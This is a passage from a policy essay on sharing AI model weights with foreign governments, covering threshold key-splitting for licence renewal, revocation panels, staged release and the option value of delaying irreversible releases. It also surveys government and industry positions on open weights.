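Any three can renew the licence. Any three can also block it, because their refusal leaves only two signatures. If two refuse, the other three can still renew. In general, when a renewal needs k signatures out of n, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block it. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few.)

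Splitting the key can separate recall from coercion if the other three states judge each case on its merits. Suppose the supplier's government refuses to renew and the ministry's government signs. The licence lapses if at least two of the other three also refuse. In a trade dispute, each of them might have a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others:

chance of a block = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

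If there were good evidence that the ministry was helping to build a biological weapon, each might have a 90% chance of refusing:

chance of a block = 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ ≈ 97%

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the arrangement could work. In the trade dispute, the supplier can still close its own service. The ministry's loss is then 20 if it keeps its copy and 40 if it loses the copy as well. With a 10% chance of losing the copy, the expected loss is about 22. A government that would lose 30 by meeting the supplier's demand would therefore do better to refuse, provided it can bear the risk of losing 40.

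If two of the other states are close allies of the supplier's government and always vote with it, their three combined keys let them block or approve any renewal on their own. The other two parties then have no say, and the ministry depends on the supplier again, even though the list of keyholders has not changed.

A different threshold can change this result:

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to block | What the supplier's side can do with three keys |
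|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Renew but not block |
| 2 | 4 | Renew but not block |
| 3 | 3 | Renew or block |
| 4 | 2 | Block but not renew |
| 5 | 1 | Block but not renew |

If one signature is enough, the ministry's own government can always renew. This fully protects it from coercion, but the model can't be recalled without its consent. If two are enough, the government needs one other signatory it can rely on, and that signatory could also help keep the model running for a ministry that was misusing it. If five are required, the government could stop its own copy by refusing to sign, but so could any other signatory.

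Standard cryptography lets several parties sign a message jointly, but the machine that enforces the result still has to resist tampering by its owner. The parties also have to agree on who may change the list of keyholders. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that an update could change which parties approve later updates and how many votes they need. If three of the five parties could approve such an update, they could remove the other two.

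### Revocation on fixed conditions

The supplier and the ministry could instead agree in advance on the grounds for switching the model off, and let a third-party panel decide whether those grounds apply. The agreement might list an attack on another country's hospitals or the loss of the weights, and exclude trade disputes. The supplier would present its evidence to the panel, and the licence would lapse only if the panel found a breach.

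A machine could check a few conditions by itself. The enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose would erase the keys if somebody opened it, and they keep this mechanism separate from the rest of the system so that nobody can trigger it remotely. It could stop some thefts without giving anyone a new way to threaten others. But a chip cannot detect whether a hacker later used an innocent-looking program against a hospital. Aarne and Petrie argue that misuse in general often depends on what people do with the results of a computation.

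A panel can consider that kind of evidence but may have trouble getting it. The supplier cannot see the prompts on a sealed machine, so the evidence would have to come from victims, investigators or the ministry's own records. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could produce signed receipts showing that certain safeguards were running, without revealing the prompts. The receipts would help with a claim that the ministry had disabled the safeguards, but not with a claim that it had found a way around them.

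The panel's independence also depends on who holds the keys. If the supplier holds them, it can ignore a ruling in the ministry's favour and let the licence lapse. If the machine needs the panel's signature, the panel can switch the model off, and so can any government able to stop the panel from meeting.

A panel that had seen Anthropic's test results might well have refused the worldwide suspension of Fable 5 in June. But hearing the evidence would have taken time, and a government that believed the danger was urgent would not have wanted to wait.

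Parties could write the legal half of this arrangement into a treaty today, but the United States has been unwilling to make even a much weaker promise. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, describes how Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign a declaration on AI supply chains. He mainly wanted a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but didn't get even an informal one. Reiners thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger of a cutoff, because the United States could pressure its allies without making its most profitable companies shut off their services. But he argues that it should still give the guarantee, since its refusal encourages Europeans to look for other suppliers.

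### Service first, weights later

Staged release needs no special hardware. The ministry first uses the model as a service, which the supplier can switch off. During this stage, the supplier watches for unexpected misuse and repairs what it can. It then hands over the weights, after which nobody can switch the model off.

Moonshot released K3 in stages, but the first stage, before the weights were released, lasted only 11 days, and a longer one would reveal more. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers widen access to a model as they demonstrate that it is safe, instead of setting a date for commercial reasons. But a patient attacker can behave well until the developer releases the weights.

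The first stage also gives the supplier a new threat, which is to delay handing over the weights. A ministry that has spent six months preparing for them has a lot to lose if the supplier finds a reason to delay, which is a form of the hold-up problem. It would want a fixed handover date, or a list of tests that the model must pass, marked by someone other than the supplier. Waiting also makes the weights less valuable. If open models catch up within four to eight months, a year of service access would make the transfer much safer but leave the ministry with a model no better than one it could download for free.

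### Why recall leaves someone with a hold

A supplier has only a few ways to make a delivered model stop. If the model runs until it receives an order to stop, the ministry can disconnect it, so the supplier has no reliable recall. If it stops unless it receives a renewal, whoever can withhold the renewal can coerce the ministry. If the machine follows fixed rules about when to stop, nobody can use it to threaten the ministry, but it can stop only the misuse that its makers foresaw and that a chip can detect. Anyone who can correct those rules later can also coerce the ministry.

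Petrie and colleagues come close to this problem when they discuss a "bill of rights" for chip owners, a minimum set of uses that the chips would always permit, whatever happened to their licences. These uses could include running a particular approved model with its safeguards in place. But they warn that an irrevocable approval is risky, because people may not learn how dangerous a model is until long after its release. An ordinary transfer of weights carries the same risk, with safeguards that are easier to remove.

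The supplier and the recipient can therefore negotiate who may recall the model, on what grounds and with how much notice, but they cannot keep recall without also keeping the power to coerce. For the ministry, the best holders of that power are parties that would act against a biological weapon but have no interest in the ministry's trade policy. A joint project with many members may find such parties more easily than a single company can, but only if no bloc of members has enough votes to refuse a renewal.

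A recipient may object that a revocable copy is just service access under another name. This is largely right if the supplier alone can let a short licence lapse, because the ministry could buy the chips and still lose the model within weeks. Even then, it would gain some protection, because the supplier could not read its files or quietly swap in a weaker model between renewals. The objection is much weaker if there is a long notice period and the keyholders are independent, because the supplier could not act quickly or alone.

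The reply is strongest when the ministry has another choice. *Sovereign by necessity?* advises dependent states to keep both the weights they have lawfully obtained and the capacity to run them, because even access to open models may depend on another government's policy. A ministry that can run K3 without anyone's permission has little reason to accept a revocable model that is only slightly better. If the revocable model is far better, the ministry can use it for daily work and keep K3 ready on chips that no licence covers. Whoever can recall the better model can then take away only its advantage over K3.

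## When an irreversible transfer is worth making

A supplier that hands over ordinary weights, with no seal or expiring licence, cannot reverse that decision, but a supplier that waits can still hand them over next year. Economists have studied this asymmetry since the 1970s, mostly for land, such as a valley that a government could dam now or later but could not restore once it was flooded. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that keeping such a choice open has a value of its own if the government expects to learn more about the consequences.

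### The value of waiting

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case misuse costs 80 in the second period. Releasing it now is worth:

10 + 10 − 0.2 × 80 = 4

The supplier could instead hold the model back for the first period, find out whether it is dangerous, and release it only if it is safe. It would lose the first 10 but never pay the 80:

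0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting is better, even though an immediate release would also do more good than harm on average.

A supplier that forgot it could learn something would choose differently. Releasing the model blind in the second period is worth 10 − 16 = −6, so this supplier would see a choice between 4 for releasing now and 0 for never releasing, and would release now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, use that term for what the new information adds to the value of waiting, here 8 − 0 = 8. It can never be negative. They distinguish it from the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 8 − 4 = 4 here and can be negative. (Usage varies. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the name to the gain over the best choice available today, which is also 4 here.)

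The result depends heavily on how likely the danger is:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 12 | 9 |
| 20% | 4 | 8 |
| 30% | −4 | 7 |

The two options are equally good when the risk is one in seven, about 14%. A supplier that could learn nothing by waiting would release at any risk below 25%. The prospect of learning therefore lowers the risk a supplier should accept but does not rule out release. Arrow and Fisher said the same about land. They argued that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which the government should then weigh against the costs as usual.

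All this assumes that the supplier releases the safe model in the second period. A ministry waiting for the weights has reason to doubt that it will, because the supplier can keep selling access and keep its leverage for as long as it delays. At a 20% risk, if the supplier keeps its promise with probability q, waiting is worth 8q, which is less than the 4 from immediate release when q is below one half. So a state that thinks the supplier will more likely break its promise than keep it should prefer immediate release. At a 10% risk, it should prefer immediate release however much it trusts the supplier, because waiting is worth at most 9, which is less than immediate release is worth.

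### What the example leaves out

Waiting helps only if it teaches the supplier something. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the same condition applies to a company deciding when to build a factory. In the example the supplier learns the truth for certain, but real tests miss things. Suppose that a test catches a share s of dangerous models and never rejects a safe one. A dangerous model that passes brings 10 and costs 80, a loss of 70:

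value of waiting = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − s) × 70

If the test catches half of the dangerous models, waiting is worth only 1, so the supplier would do better to release now. Waiting is the better choice only if the test catches more than 71% of them. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is the right kind of test, but nobody knows what share of dangerous models such a test would catch.

A supplier can also learn some things only by releasing a model. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company drills exploratory wells to learn whether a field is worth developing. When people can learn only by acting, there is a stronger case for acting a little. A supplier can study a model's abilities in the laboratory and watch for misuse on a hosted service, but it cannot fully see what outside developers will build from the weights, or how attackers will alter them,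 until the weights are released. Releasing a smaller model first might serve the same purpose as an exploratory well. But Fisher and Hanemann thought that research, rather than development itself, usually settles questions about environmental damage. The same is probably true of biological risk from AI, because experts can test a model without publishing it.

Waiting can also do lasting damage. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where delaying controls avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Similarly, a ministry that waits three years for weights may spend that time reorganizing its work around a foreign AI service.

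Attackers and defenders may also find substitutes while a model is withheld. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares how quickly each group can do this, for example by stealing the model, distilling it or using a foreign one. In the paper's baseline, well-resourced attackers take a little over a year on average, and ordinary defenders almost a year and a half. After one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so withholding the model holds back a larger share of defenders than of attackers. The order reverses if these attackers take five years on average and defenders eight months, in which case 82% of the attackers and 22% of the defenders would still have no substitute after one year. Casual attackers, who can't steal or distill anything, gain almost the full benefit of a release in both cases.

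Commey also calculates how often a head start for selected defenders works, meaning that they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With the baseline figures, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If the defenders are five times slower and the attackers about four times faster, it works 11% of the time, and a longer head start barely helps.

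Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and open weights with minimal safeguards in 7%. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions instead of estimating them, so these percentages are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent control did best in 32% of cases, and with narrower ones in only 8%. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether to release a model's weights.

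The example also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The ministry benefits, strangers suffer the misuse, and the supplier loses leverage, which the calculation leaves out. Commey notes that a company selling hosted access may therefore withhold too much, while a company that profits from a model's popularity may release too readily. A government that values its leverage over other states has the same incentive as the first company to conclude that a model needs more testing before release.

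### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

A state that shares AI with others can share benefits or power. Benefit-sharing gives the recipient something useful without greatly changing what either side can do to the other. Examples include cheap medicines, a share of profits and monitored access to a model. Power-sharing makes the recipient substantially stronger relative to the provider, for example by giving it frontier weights or a veto over what a joint project builds.

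The service was worth 100 to the finance ministry and its own copy of the weights was worth 80, but having the copy reduced the value the supplier could threaten to take away, from 40 to 20. The copy therefore gave the ministry more power but less benefit than the service did.

Transferring money is not clearly separate from transferring power. A large irrevocable payment could buy the recipient its own chips, while the weights of an old model confer little power if anyone can download something similar.

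GovAI's 2025 report on benefit-sharing identifies three motives for it, which call for different approaches. If the aim is economic growth in poorer countries, price and infrastructure matter more than control. In early 2025, a million input tokens and a million output tokens on a leading Claude model cost about $18 in total, roughly 17% of Ethiopia's monthly GDP per person. About a third of the world's people also lacked reliable internet access. Weights would help these people less than subsidies and internet cables would, unless somebody nearby could run the model cheaply for them.

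The second motive is self-determination, which service access can undermine. GovAI warns that a state which plans around promised benefits and then loses them may end up more dependent than before. The third motive is geopolitical. A leading state offers AI in return for support, such as compliance with safety standards. The power to withdraw access helps the leading state by giving the recipient a continuing reason to comply, but it makes the offer unattractive to a state that wants independence. GovAI acknowledges this conflict, noting that those with geopolitical aims may see coercion as an advantage.

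A project that wanted a rival to stop building frontier models would probably have to share power, because the rival would be giving up its best fallback, and with only a revocable account it would depend on the project for access. But GovAI also cites research suggesting that sharing technology with a state that is slightly behind can encourage it to race, since it then has a better chance of winning. Giving the rival weights in exchange for stopping therefore makes sense only if the project can check that it has stopped.

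### Applying this to a joint project

The benefit of 10 in the example is the improvement over what outside states already have. At a 20% risk, an immediate transfer beats waiting only if the improvement is above about 13 per period:

- If outsiders have poor alternatives and would gain 15, transferring now is worth 30 − 16 = 14, and waiting is worth 12.
- If they already run a good open model and would gain only 4, transferring now is worth 8 − 16 = −8, and waiting is worth 3.2.
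- If attackers can already use that open model too, the transfer adds less danger. With an extra misuse cost of 20 instead of 80, transferring now is worth 8 − 4 = 4, and waiting is still worth 3.2.

Handing over a model at once is hardest to justify when the model is well ahead of the public frontier and the recipient states are already managing well with something like Kimi K3. Those states gain little from it, while an attacker who got hold of it could gain a lot.

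The number of recipients has a less obvious effect. Suppose that fifty outside states would each gain 0.2 per period, for the same total of 10. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the harm occurs only if a recipient loses the weights. Each recipient has a 2% chance of losing them in any year, as in the earlier example, and the two periods together last three years. For ten recipients, the chance of at least one loss is 45%, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.45 × 80 = 3.6.

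| Recipients | Benefit over both periods | Expected misuse cost | Transfer now | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 10 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 9 |

Waiting is better if the model would go to one, ten or twenty-five recipients, but transferring now is better if it would go to all fifty. Each new recipient adds the same benefit but less risk than the one before, because another recipient may well have lost the weights already. So giving the model to ten states may carry almost half the risk of giving it to all fifty, for a fifth of the benefit.

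A small group makes more sense if the project can choose careful members. If ten recipients each had a 0.5% annual risk, the expected harm would fall to 1.1, and transferring now would be worth 2.9, compared with 1.8 for waiting. A late leak also does less harm if public models keep catching up. The table omits the supplier's leverage, which falls with each state that receives the weights. Even when all fifty states should get them, a project that wanted to keep its influence might prefer to give them to only ten.

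A project could transfer last year's model, which adds little danger by now, and offer its newest only as a service. The project could then still withdraw the model whose risks it understood least. The ministry would have a minimum capability that nobody could take away, though this arrangement suits processing tax files better than defending networks.

### Positions on releasing weights

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a joint letter from technology companies dated July 2026, defends open weights most confidently. It concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. It therefore opposes "premature restrictions" and wants protections tied to "real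 and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for small or repairable harms, but by the time a catastrophic harm had been demonstrated, it would be too late to stop the model that caused it. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, although that doesn't make their argument about defenders wrong.

*Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay by the founder of the open-source web software Drupal, takes a similar view but allows for exceptions. It argues that a government should block a release only if there is clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with the tools people can already use, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By July 2026, its author had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, but expected one in time. The essay also reports that Anthropic's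 chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, puts the burden of proof on the developer. In its report, Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered release in which government safety institutes would set the thresholds for each step towards openness and document the tests, since formal international standards take too long. In the worked example, this would raise the share of dangerous models that testing catches, and so make waiting more worthwhile. The proposal's weakness is that it needs wide agreement. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic kept Opus 4 closed and flagged a possible risk that it would help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published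 a model that scored higher on general benchmarks.

American policy has mostly favoured release. In 2024, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open models, but to monitor them and keep the option of restricting some classes later. This preserves the government's choice about future models, but not about any released in the meantime. In a review of policy since then, Commey notes that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also supports open weights, along with exports of complete American AI systems to allies.

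In August 2026, the White House showed companies a plan for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt open models. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, the tests cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though an open model could face review later if its abilities jumped. The exemption makes some sense while open models trail closed ones, but it leaves out the models that a company can't withdraw after release.

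That month the White House also left open-weight AI off a list of 15 critical technologies, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). The omission is at most a weak sign that the administration's support has limits. Foreign governments have more reason to care whether the testing plan would stop companies from sharing models with them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed this as still unclear in mid-October, because the administration had not published the plan.

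A foreign state that asks for a model's weights wants much the same protection that the United States seeks for its own agencies. Commey describes a June 2026 national security memorandum that tells American agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling or materially changing the AI systems their missions rely on.

Others would share access but not weights. GovAI suggests that developers offer frontier models through controlled interfaces, at least at first, and Forethought's proposed project would give outsiders a restricted API. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, considers a bargain in which the United States guarantees access in return for safety commitments. The memo identifies serious obstacles, because many states don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner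 and worry less about catastrophic risks than about jobs and dependence. The suspension of Fable 5 reinforced the concern about dependence. Sharing only access preserves the ability to stop a dangerous model, but the states it is meant to reassure have little reason to value that ability while only Washington can use it.

Advocates for excluded countries object to more than the choice between access and weights. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that "sharing" can be a form of dependence, because the countries that own the technology decide what to share. They compare this with global health, where poorer countries supply genetic material for research but seldom receive the resulting products. Their objection is compatible with limits on release. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, combine technology transfer and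 a share of the economic gains with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Wiaterek and Snoeij want these countries to find out what they can bargain with, and suggest that India's huge market might let it demand better terms. The Stanford memo adds India's data and Brazil's energy as sources of leverage. It also warns that a state may be able to use such leverage only once, before suppliers find alternatives. If so, a government would do better to use it to get something the supplier can't take back, such as weights and the chips to run them, than to get another promise of access. States with nothing to bargain with would have to rely on what others choose to publish.
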